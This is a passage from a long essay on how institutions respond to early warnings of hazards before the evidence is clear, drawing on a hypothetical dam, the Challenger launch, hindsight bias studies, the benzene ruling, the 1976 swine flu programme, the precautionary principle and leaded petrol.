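# Acting on early warnings before the evidence of a hazard is clear

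## Why some well-reasoned warnings fail to persuade

An early warning is a reasoned claim that a hazard exists or is coming, made before the harm is widely visible. Regulators, health ministries, central banks and companies constantly receive such claims from their own staff and from outsiders, and they can't act on all of them. People gave early warnings about leaded petrol, the ozone layer, pandemics and the 2008 financial crisis, and are now giving them about advanced AI, where the outcome is still unknown. The hard cases are warnings that may be sound but that the people in charge cannot assess. How institutions should respond to these is an old question in risk regulation, and it has no agreed answer.

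In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a water authority has written a computer model of how water seeps through the ground under a forty-year-old dam. According to the model, the dam has a one in ten chance of failing within ten years. Nobody else has run the model. The dam looks fine. Its face is dry, and inspectors passed it in the spring. The authority's director, who trained as an accountant, can lower the reservoir, which would deprive local farmers of a season's irrigation, or leave it full and risk a flood in the town below.

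The director has received an illegible warning, which is one whose grounds the people who must decide cannot yet check or follow, however good those grounds are. Illegibility depends on the reader. If a second seepage specialist spends a week with the model and reports in plain words that it holds up, the director can more or less follow the engineer's argument, even though neither the argument nor the dam has changed. Calling a warning illegible does not imply that it is sound, because a crank's warning is also hard to follow, and the two can look the same to the director.

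The term "legible" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who studied how states came to see the people they ruled. In *Seeing Like a State*, he describes the premodern state as "partially blind" because it knew little about its subjects' wealth, land or even identity, and had no common measure for translating local knowledge. Permanent surnames, land registers and standard weights made society legible, meaning easy for officials to record and compare from the centre. In an essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott gives the example of a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work well locally, but several other towns nearby also have a Durham Road, so an injured driver who gives that name to an ambulance dispatcher hasn't identified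 the road, which the state's maps label Route 77.

Much of this carries over to warnings. The people of Guilford know exactly where their road goes, so what an office finds illegible needn't be vague or mistaken. Scott also remarks that an outsider who can't read the terrain has to rely on a "local tracker", who may then manipulate the outsider. The director who calls in a seepage specialist is in the same position, particularly if most seepage specialists work for dam owners. (Wei Dai, in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, uses the same pair of words for AI safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can or can't easily understand.)

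### Weak evidence, unreadable evidence and low standing

A warning can fail to persuade for several quite different reasons. If an engineer warns a director about a hazard and is sent away, the evidence may be weak because the model rests on only two boreholes. The evidence may also be strong but too technical for the director to follow, with data from plenty of boreholes and forty pages of differential equations. Or the director may not have considered the evidence at all, because the engineer is twenty-six and complained about the car park last year.

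In principle, one can tell why a warning failed by changing one thing at a time. The first step is to give the file to a competent stranger. If the stranger isn't convinced, the evidence is probably weak and more boreholes are needed. If the stranger is convinced, a well-known professor can take the same file to the director. If the director then acts, he or she was reacting to the messenger. If the director still can't make sense of the file, someone needs to explain it. In practice, hardly anyone runs such a test, and the causes occur together.

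The evidence was mixed on the evening of 27 January 1986, when engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger below 53°F. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. The engineers were worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. Rubber hardens in the cold and takes longer to seal the joint, so hot gas can get past. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the engineer Roger Boisjoly pointed to a flight of January 1985, the coldest so far at 53°F, which had left a long arc of jet-black grease between the seals. Somebody on the line replied that a flight at 75°F had leaked as well. When others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".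 During a break in the call, his colleague Arnold Thompson put a pad of paper in front of Thiokol's managers and tried again to sketch the problem with the joint, but stopped when he realised he wasn't getting through. The managers then conferred among themselves and withdrew the advice. Challenger broke apart shortly after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven of its crew.

Commentators have disagreed about why the Challenger warning failed. In the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account, summarised in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. Edward Tufte, who writes on the visual display of data, argued that the evidence was good enough and blamed the engineers for not charting it clearly and convincingly, a charge that the Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* examines.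 Rank also seems to have mattered. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and nobody polled Boisjoly on the final decision.

The testimony suggests that the warning failed because the engineers had too little data. Boisjoly said that he had been trying since October to get measurements of how well the seals spring back, and he had none to show. But the lack of data was decisive only because of the burden of proof, the rule for who loses if neither harm nor safety can be shown. Before an ordinary flight, the contractor had to show that the rocket was ready. That evening, the engineers had to show that it wasn't, and they couldn't. Lund told the Challenger commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that they couldn't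 have proved it, since five of the seals didn't fail. Under the usual rule, the same modest evidence would have been enough to justify waiting for a warmer day.

### Where illegibility comes from

A warning with strong grounds can still be hard to read, and there are five common reasons.

A well-reasoned warning may fail to persuade because the harm has been predicted but not observed. Before a leak occurs, for example, a director can examine only the model that predicts it, whereas anyone can see an actual leak.

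The harm may be slow, or visible only in statistics. In the late eighteenth century, German foresters began to replace mixed woodland with straight rows of spruce or pine. Scott writes in a Cato Unbound essay that the new forests gave steady yields for nearly a century while the soil deteriorated. Someone watching the timber figures during that time would not have seen the damage.

The judgement behind a warning may rest on tacit skill, which its owner can't fully put into words or numbers. Scott calls this *mētis*, knowledge that comes only from practical experience. Boisjoly had inspected the flown boosters in person and was sure the blackness of the grease meant something, but he couldn't quantify it.

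A warning may fail to persuade because an interested party holds the data. If the firm that built a dam keeps the borehole records to itself, an engineer who warns about the dam can't complete the case, and the director who receives the warning can't check it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies on neglected hazards, describes businesses going further and manufacturing doubt about the science behind a warning.

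Finally, a warning may fail to persuade because nothing like the hazard has happened before. In August 1999, analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration listed a suicide hijacking among the things al-Qaeda might attempt. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, they judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. This was a sensible inference from earlier hijackings.

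### Four outcomes and who pays for them

The dam is either dangerous or it isn't, and the director either acts in time or doesn't.

| Outcome | Is the hazard real? | Does the director act in time? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Yes | Yes | The farmers, who lose their water; the town escapes and may never know it |
| Miss | Yes | No | The town; afterwards, the director's reputation |
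| False alarm, acted on | No | Yes | The farmers, for nothing; afterwards the engineer, and perhaps the next person with a warning |
| Correct dismissal | No | No | Hardly anyone, except the engineer, whose standing drops |

A false alarm is a warning of a hazard that turns out not to exist or not to matter, whether people act on the warning or correctly dismiss it. A needless precaution is a measure taken against a hazard later shown, with high confidence, not to exist.

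That high confidence is hard to gain. If the director lowers the reservoir and the dam stands, the farmers can't tell a hit from a false alarm, because in both cases their fields dry out and there is no flood. Finding out would require a study of the foundations, and few people will pay for one once the worry has passed. A miss needs no such study, because everyone can see the flood. As a result, misses are recorded as misses, while many hits are probably mistaken for false alarms.

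The table also shows why a director's incentives can differ from the town's. The farmers complain this summer, but the flood, if it comes, may happen under the next director.

### Why case histories mislead

Much of what people believe about early warnings comes from case histories, which are written after the outcome is known. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter wrote of Pearl Harbor, in a passage that the 9/11 Commission quotes, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

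In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested whether people judge an ending to be more likely once they are told it happened (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reprinted in a medical journal as Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students short descriptions of obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible endings for each. Some students read only the description. The others also read a final sentence stating the ending, which for most of them was false. All of them then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the description. In one run, students who had read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an ending as more likely if they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

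The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the description had mattered. One fact was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In another run, students who thought the British had won rated it 5.78, those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11, and those who had read no ending rated it 4.28. This finding bears most directly on warnings. After a dam bursts, an engineer's memo warning about it is obviously the document that mattered, even though it was one of many in the director's tray the day before.

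In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an ending to answer as if they hadn't, and they still overestimated what they would have known. The size of the effect is uncertain, however. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replication attempts, lists three for the paper. Chen and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants, but two later attempts failed. In one of these, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. These results are a reason to distrust any particular number from these short, emotionally neutral stories, but less of a reason to doubt the bias itself, which *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports from a wide range of experiments and real-world settings.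 The same review finds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might.

Some of the shift may be real learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to replicate a study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023), which found that hindsight bias in estimates of countries' populations went together with better estimates for new countries. Likewise, someone who has read about a burst dam ought to take the next seepage model more seriously. But it doesn't follow that the director should have known. The Challenger commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the people who approved the launch would have done so had they known all the facts. That may be true, but the commissioners already knew which facts to look at.

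Hindsight distorts the single case, and selection distorts the whole collection. Imagine a hundred engineers who write a hundred worried memos about a hundred dams, five of which fail. Five inquiries then turn up five prescient memos, and a reader of inquiries concludes that engineers who worry about dams are always right. The base rate, meaning the share of comparable past warnings that proved true, looks more like five in a hundred. (Even that could be too low, since some of the other ninety-five dams may be standing because somebody read the memo and did something.)

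Real collections of warnings have the same fault, because an inquiry into one attack has little reason to collect memos about attacks that never happened. The 9/11 Commission found one prescient analysis of an aircraft plot, written by a Justice Department trial attorney, apparently on personal initiative. It also heard from Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism official, that warnings of threats from al-Qaeda and others numbered in the tens of thousands, "probably hundreds of thousands".

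Most of the European Environment Agency's cases are missed hazards, and the agency acknowledges that its first volume, in 2001, lacked cases of needless precaution. The 2013 volume looks for such cases and concludes that they are "few and far between". But its editors took advice on topics from, among others, members of an academy devoted to occupational and environmental health, and they approached only authors who had already studied the case in question extensively. Although this produces well-informed chapters, it is a poor way to find out how often warnings are right, because people seldom spend a career on a suspected hazard that turned out not to be real.

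### Five views of what to do

The director, meanwhile, still has to decide about the reservoir. There are five main views of how an institution should treat a warning like the engineer's:

- Wait for evidence: keep the reservoir full until somebody can show that the dam is unsound.
- Act on reasonable concern: lower the water now if the grounds for worry are reasonable, even without proof.
- Start small and tighten: lower it a little, install gauges, and agree in advance which reading would mean emptying it.
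- Compare chances with costs: act once the chance of a flood is high enough to justify the lost harvest.
- Judge the warner: if nobody can assess the model, assess the engineer's record, skill and interests.

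## The case for waiting until a hazard can be shown

People who would have the director leave the reservoir full can object to the policy of acting on one unchecked model without thinking the engineer is wrong. A water authority with thirty dams probably has thirty people who worry about them, and if one such model justifies emptying one reservoir, it is hard to see why the next one wouldn't justify emptying another. Farmers would then go without water most summers. Sending inspectors and money to a suspect dam also takes them from elsewhere, possibly from the dam that is really leaking.

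The American scholars Aaron Wildavsky and Cass Sunstein did much to develop this view. Wildavsky, a political scientist, argued that people mostly become safer by trying things, seeing what goes wrong and repairing it. He thought a society that tries to prevent every conceivable harm uses up the wealth and knowledge it needs to deal with the harms that do occur. Sunstein, a legal scholar, criticised the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full proof is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. He mainly objected to a stricter version that forbids any step that might do serious harm. Precautions can do serious harm too, so this version often forbids them as well. The director has this problem, since lowering a reservoir too fast can make the upstream slope of an earth dam slip.

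American regulators had to choose between two such risks in the late 1970s. Nitrites, the salts that cure bacon and ham, can react in the body to form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. But nitrites also hold back the bacterium that causes botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning, and nobody had found a single substitute that did everything they do. Given the danger of botulism, the regulators reasonably decided against a ban, but they still acted to reduce the cancer risk. As Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), regulators made producers use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders nitrosamine formation. Within about a year, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines.

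Another argument for waiting is that it limits officials' power. An official who may act on mere concern can act on whichever concern gets the most newspaper coverage, or on one that a company has raised about a rival's product. If the official first has to meet a standard of evidence that outsiders can check, a judge or the farmers affected by the decision can ask to see the figures.

### The benzene ruling

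In 1980, the US Supreme Court applied a standard of this kind to benzene, a liquid found in solvents and petrol. Scientists agreed that breathing a lot of it can cause leukaemia. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The dispute was over whether anyone had shown that benzene was dangerous at 10 parts per million.

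Most of the evidence came from much higher exposures. Turkish shoemakers who developed leukaemia had worked in air with 150 to 650 parts per million. A government study of two Ohio factories found seven leukaemia deaths among 748 workers, where 1.4 would have been normal, and put their exposure at no more than 15 parts per million. But the researchers had taken that figure from a 1946 report on one of the factories, and five of the seven dead had worked at the other, where a 1948 survey found levels well over 100. The remaining evidence from low exposures was a Dow Chemical study, which found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers instead of the expected 0.2. The three had apparently never breathed more than 9 parts per million. Dow's researchers didn't regard this as proof, because all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and none of the more heavily exposed workers had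 died of leukaemia.

OSHA's policy for any substance known to cause cancer was to assume that no level was safe unless industry showed otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could manage. OSHA estimated that its new benzene limit would reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers and require employers to spend about $266 million on equipment, plus $187 million to $205 million in first-year running costs. In the refineries that produced benzene, the cost came to $82,000 for each of 300 workers. An industry witness calculated that the limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected the calculation but had no estimate of its own.

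The court struck the limit down. Justice John Paul Stevens, in an opinion that three other justices joined in whole or in part, put the burden on OSHA to prove that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million was "at least more likely than not" to present a significant risk. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but that a one in a thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal might well be. He also objected that OSHA's policy would have let it impose enormous costs, for little discernible benefit, over every one of the thousands of known or suspected carcinogens in workplaces.

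This position is more moderate than "wait for proof" suggests. Stevens did not ask for scientific certainty, and he denied that OSHA would have to wait for workers to die. The agency could set a limit based on imperfect evidence, require medical tests for workers exposed below it, and tighten the limit if the tests found harm. He also did not require OSHA to compare costs and benefits. The US Supreme Court took up that question the following year and upheld limits on cotton dust that OSHA had set without such a comparison.

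Even so, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law journal's comment on the case, calls the ruling a major setback for the agency, and a later case suggests why. Medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills had biological effects similar to those of dust in cotton textile mills. According to a court filing by the US Department of Justice, they unanimously recommended medical surveillance of the workers, partly to find out how large the risk was. In 1985, the Secretary of Labor applied the benzene test and found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits would reduce, so the experts' concern justified looking for evidence but not setting a limit in the meantime.

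The test is also awkward for hazards that are unlikely but very large. Suppose the director thinks there is a three in ten chance that the engineer's model is right, and that otherwise the dam is sound. Since the model gives a one in ten chance of failure within ten years, the overall chance is 3%, which is thirty times Stevens's one in a thousand. But on a literal reading the engineer fails the test, because it is more likely than not that nothing is wrong with the dam. For a hazard like benzene, this may be tolerable. Many people breathe the same vapour for years, and if it is harming them, somebody can eventually count the cases and lower the limit for the rest. A dam offers no such series of small harms to count. (Slow harm is no guarantee of a prompt response either, since a similar burden of proof helped to put leaded petrol back on sale in the 1920s.)

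### The swine flu programme of 1976

The best-known example of a government acting when it should have waited is the American campaign against swine flu. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary as the campaign was ending, asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, both at Harvard, to draw lessons from it. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they reconstructed the decisions from official files and interviews with as many participants as they could reach.

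In January 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey began to fall ill with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The state's chief epidemiologist, Martin Goldfield, bet the senior army doctor that the camp had an influenza epidemic, and the doctor sent samples to settle the bet. Several contained the usual flu virus of the time, but others contained one that the state laboratory couldn't identify. On 12 February, the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta identified it as swine flu in four of the men, including the one who had died.

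The CDC had good reasons to worry. Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, many of them young adults. The virus had since been confined to pigs, so hardly anybody under 50 had antibodies against it. Leading specialists also assumed that a pandemic always followed when the surface proteins of the flu virus changed this much, and they expected the next one by about 1979. Nobody at the CDC had particular reason to think that the Fort Dix virus was as deadly as the 1918 virus, but no laboratory test could rule it out.

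Over the next month, investigators looked for the virus elsewhere. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits at Fort Dix had caught it, of whom thirteen had fallen ill and one had died. Outside the camp, the only human cases they found anywhere in the world were ones they could trace to pigs.

On 10 March, the CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met to decide what to recommend. It had little time, because manufacturers grow flu vaccine in hens' eggs and needed to know soon what to make for the winter. Most members later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none gave a figure at the meeting. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked at what point they would stop preparing to immunise everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. David Sencer, the CDC's director, had discussed stockpiling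 with his staff the day before, and they had rejected it. A flu shot takes two weeks to work, whereas the virus makes people ill within days, and they feared that air travellers would spread it across the country before clinics could respond.

The reported risk grew as the news moved up through the government. Sencer wrote a memorandum describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. It asked for a single decision, "go or no go", on making the vaccine and giving it to the whole population, at a cost of $134 million. On 15 March, David Mathews, then health secretary, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill one million Americans that year. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that this was far from what the committee had thought. Some members may have had the same figure in mind for the chance that the virus would spread and, separately, for the chance that it would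 be severe. If both were 2%, the chance of another pandemic like that of 1918 was one in 2,500. If both were 20%, it was one in 25.

President Gerald Ford did look for dissent. On 24 March, he gathered leading scientists at the White House, though Alexander wasn't invited. He asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and heard none. He then offered to listen to anyone's doubts in private, and waited for a few moments in the Oval Office. One of the experts later regretted not telling him that they should hold off immunising people until they were sure the threat was real. Ford went straight to the press room and announced that he would ask Congress for enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

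Officials often have more to fear from acting than from waiting, as the director does with the farmers, but in this case they had more to fear from waiting. Mathews thought that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to bother. One participant in the White House discussions called Sencer's memorandum "a gun to our head", because it would have leaked if they had turned it down. Sencer and several of his advisers also saw the programme as a chance to win public support for preventive medicine. These motives did not make them dishonest, but few of the people in the room had a reason to ask awkward questions.

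By July, there had been no new outbreak. Hansen and Tickner describe a British experiment in which researchers gave the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms, and the researchers concluded that mass immunisation was unnecessary. Most specialists felt that the odds of a pandemic were dropping every week. Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper said that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. His answer was accurate but gave Ford no new information. In Neustadt and Fineberg's words, "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown'". Ford decided to carry on.

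The programme nearly collapsed that summer anyway, because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits. Then a mysterious illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania, and for four days it looked as if it might be swine flu. It wasn't, but Congress soon passed a law making the government take on the claims. Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh shortly after getting their shots at the same clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. Tests cleared the vaccine, and the deaths were evidently a coincidence of a kind bound to happen when a programme vaccinates many old people. By mid-December, more than 40 million people had received a shot, twice as many as in any earlier flu season.

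In late November, a doctor in Minnesota reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, after a flu shot. Denton Peterson, who ran the state's immunisation programme, called the CDC, where a surveillance physician showed no interest in a single case. Peterson searched the medical literature and found earlier reports of such cases. "We felt we were sitting on a bomb," he said later. Within a week he had three more cases, and others turned up in Alabama and New Jersey. The CDC then surveyed neurologists in eleven states, and the first results suggested that the syndrome was more common among the vaccinated. On 16 December, Cooper suspended the programme.

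According to an estimate from early 1977, vaccination made the syndrome about eleven times more likely, but the risk was still only about one in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it one in two million. For 40 million people, that is roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. Few people would have hesitated to accept such a risk in a severe pandemic, but there was no pandemic. That autumn, there was only one human case of swine flu that doctors couldn't trace directly to pigs, in Concordia, Missouri. The federal government had spent over $100 million on the programme, and Hansen and Tickner report that it later faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid out $83 million in compensation.

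### Making the vaccine and using it

Neustadt and Fineberg's most important criticism is that Sencer combined two decisions. The decision to make the vaccine was urgent because of the eggs needed to produce it, but the decision to inject it could have waited. Injection was also much more dangerous, because the vaccine could cause side effects only once people received it. Sencer could have ordered the vaccine in March and made its use depend on a trigger, an observation agreed in advance that sets off a stated measure. They suggest a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer's staff thought this would be too slow, and they may have been right, although leading sceptics in the states later claimed that they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak.

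Neustadt and Fineberg also wanted experts to put numbers on their judgements. If one adviser says 2% and another says 20%, somebody is likely to ask why, and both will have to explain. Advisers can also lower the number later. The doctors disliked the idea, and Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused to give a number, because they thought it unprofessional to present a guess as science. For advisers who won't give numbers, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking a version of Alexander's question: what evidence would make us change course, and to what? If the committee had answered it in March, Ford could have checked the answer against the evidence in July.

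Their other main complaint was that Sencer had prepared for the worst case and neglected the likely one. Almost everyone except the virologist Edwin Kilbourne had told him that a pandemic probably wouldn't come. If none came, a large vaccination campaign with unusually good surveillance would produce a list of side effects and no visible benefit, and people might not believe the CDC's next warning.

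Neustadt and Fineberg thought that "all-out action was a mistake" without a manifest danger, but they did not object to starting production at the first hint of a killer virus, long before anybody could prove that one was coming. A director who followed their advice would leave the reservoir full for now, but would also clear the outlet gates and decide which gauge readings would mean opening them.

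The financial case for waiting isn't clear either. Hansen and Tickner cite figures that put the cost to the United States at about $7 billion for the 1957 pandemic and about $3.9 billion for the 1968 one. If the $134 million programme could have prevented a loss of that size entirely, it would have been worth its planned cost at a pandemic probability of 2% to 3.5%, near the bottom of the range committee members had in mind. The real threshold was higher, because the programme could hardly have prevented the whole loss and this calculation leaves out the lawsuits and side effects, but it was perhaps not above 20%. Hansen and Tickner think the decision wasn't obviously wrong, even in hindsight. The criticism of the single decision is harder to dismiss as hindsight, because Alexander made much the same point at the March meeting, when nobody knew what the virus would do.

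### How common needless precautions are

The swine flu case shows that a needless precaution can do real harm, but not how often governments take one. Critics of precaution have published many lists of supposed examples, and Hansen and Tickner set out to check them. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged cases, most from a few sources, including Allan Mazur's study of 31 warnings and a 1995 book by Wildavsky.

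They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They took the phrase "high confidence" from a scale used in climate science, where it means a confidence of 67% to 95%. For each case they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at reviews by national agencies, and used individual journal articles only if there were no reviews.

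Only four of the 88 cases passed. In about a third, the risk turned out to be real. Wildavsky, for example, had argued that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, but a federal research programme reported in 1996 that it had damaged sensitive spruce and fir forests at high elevations in the eastern United States. Hansen and Tickner judged that the evidence wasn't yet conclusive in roughly another third, including the health risks of mobile phones. Most of the remaining cases were alarms that regulators had never acted on, cases where the critics had considered only one of several dangers, and trade-offs between risks, such as the one over nitrites.

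Swine flu was one of the four cases. Another was saccharin, an artificial sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats. Congress required a warning label on it in 1977 and repealed the requirement in 2000, after scientists concluded that the way it causes cancer in rats doesn't apply to humans. The third was food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects in food. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed it for canned bacon in 1963, but withdrew permission in 1968 after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and then held back further approvals for years. A World Health Organization review in 1981 found food irradiated at the usual doses to be safe. The last was southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture arranged for farmers to plant extra corn because it expected the disease to return and destroy much of the harvest. This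 is an odd example of a risk that didn't exist, because the disease did return, though it did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of needless precaution is "misplaced". Their review appeared in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a report broadly in favour of precaution. Their definition also keeps the number of false alarms small, because it excludes cases in which no regulator restricted the suspected hazard. Such false alarms can still do harm. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between autism and the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella, vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell, although no regulator had restricted the vaccine and health authorities continued to recommend it. Large studies found no link.

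The demand for high confidence excludes even more cases, because it is very difficult to show that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner were writing, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer in humans. A limit on a harmless chemical could therefore stay in force for decades without qualifying as needless. If all the undecided cases eventually proved harmless and met the other condition, the number of needless precautions would rise from four to more than thirty. The burden of proof matters as much here as it did for benzene, which OSHA assumed was dangerous at 10 parts per million until somebody showed that this level was safe. A reviewer who requires high confidence of safety before calling a precaution needless gives the precaution a similar benefit of the doubt.

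We also can't use four out of 88 to estimate what share of all precautions are needless, because nobody drew the 88 at random from the precautions governments have taken. They came largely from critics looking for the most embarrassing examples. The review does show that these critics were often wrong about their own examples, since even on the most generous count, well over half of the 88 don't qualify as needless.

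The four cases also differ greatly in how much harm the mistake did. Saccharin stayed on sale with a label that could later be removed. The extra corn could still be used. Consumers who couldn't buy irradiated food could rely on clean kitchens and factories, though some probably suffered food poisoning that irradiation would have prevented. Only the swine flu programme involved vaccinating healthy people, 40 million of them, and the vaccinations could not be undone when no pandemic came.

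## The case for acting on reasonable grounds for concern

Supporters of precaution accept that acting too early can do harm, but they think institutions act too late far more often. If a second specialist reads a dam's seepage model and finds the first specialist's concern reasonable, supporters would have the dam's director lower the reservoir now and look for proof afterwards. They usually appeal to the precautionary principle, which grew out of the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, of West German environmental policy in the 1970s.

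Under the weak form of the principle, lack of full proof is no excuse for delay. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, includes this form and adds that the measures should be cost-effective. The weak form rules out one argument for waiting but doesn't oblige anyone to act, so a director who accepts it may still leave the reservoir full because the farmers need the water. The strong form, found in the Wingspread Statement that a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Under a rule like this, the reservoir would stay low until the dam's owner had shown that the dam was sound.

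An intermediate position between these two forms is that different measures need different levels of proof. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws together the cases in its 2001 volume, gives several examples. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while the European Commission's policy on precaution requires only "reasonable grounds for concern". Under a 1973 Swedish law, regulators could restrict a chemical on a scientific suspicion of risk, but a manufacturer who said the same chemical was safe had to show this beyond reasonable doubt. Similarly, the director might pay for new boreholes on a suspicion, lower the water on reasonable grounds for concern, and demolish the dam only on very strong evidence.

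The agency's editors also give a statistical reason for not waiting. Scientists usually accept an effect as real only if chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in twenty. This protects them from false alarms, but a small study can easily miss a real effect, and officials may be reassured when it finds nothing. In other cases, nobody has looked for the effect. British officials cited the lack of evidence that cows passed BSE, or mad cow disease, to their calves. Research on this began only in 1989, three years after vets identified the disease, and eventually showed that cows did pass it on.

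The agency's twelve lessons are, in plainer words:

1. Allow for ignorance, as well as for known risks and uncertainties.
2. Pay for long-term monitoring and for research into early warnings.
3. Look for blind spots in the science and try to fill them.
4. Remove whatever stops one discipline from learning from another.
5. Judge a product by the way people really use it.
6. Examine the claimed benefits as closely as the risks.
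7. Compare alternatives, and prefer varied technologies that are easy to change.
8. Use the knowledge of lay and local people as well as specialists.
9. Take account of the assumptions and values of different groups.
10. Keep regulators independent of interested parties, while still listening to them.
11. Remove obstacles to learning and action within institutions.
12. Act to reduce harm when there are reasonable grounds for concern, instead of analysing for ever.

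Even someone who prefers to wait could sensibly follow most of this advice, and only the last item is about when to act. The advice also comes from a collection of mostly missed hazards, although Hansen and Tickner later searched for needless precautions and found only four. The lessons are easier to judge against a single case, and supporters of precaution have no better one than leaded petrol.

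### Leaded petrol and the deaths of 1924

In December 1921, chemists at General Motors' laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead stopped a gallon of petrol from "knocking". Knock, the rattle an engine makes when fuel burns too fast in the cylinder, had kept engineers from building engines that compress the fuel more and so get more work out of it. Treating a gallon cost about a penny.

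Doctors had known for centuries that lead is a poison. In October 1922, four months before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. According to the historians Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, the head of the service's chemistry division opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and suggested relying on industry for data. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then wrote to the chairman of DuPont, which was going to make the lead additive. Thomas Midgley of General Motors, who had led the research, replied that the company had thought very seriously about the question but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would be free of detectable lead.

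In the last week of October 1924, men making tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to have hallucinations and tremors. Of the 49 who worked in the plant, five died within days and 35 others fell seriously ill. A supervisor told reporters that the men had probably gone insane "because they worked too hard". Reporters then learned of earlier deaths at General Motors in Dayton and at a DuPont plant that workers called the House of the Butterflies, because poisoned men there snatched at imaginary insects. In 1925, a critic of the industry put the total number of deaths at between 11 and 15, while the historian Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, counts at least 19.

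After the deaths at the refinery, New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol. But the men who died had handled the pure lead additive, which drivers bought diluted to about one part in 1,300. Clark had described a different danger, that exhaust fumes would slowly spread small amounts of lead over everybody. Nobody had seen this happen, and the refinery deaths did not show that it would.

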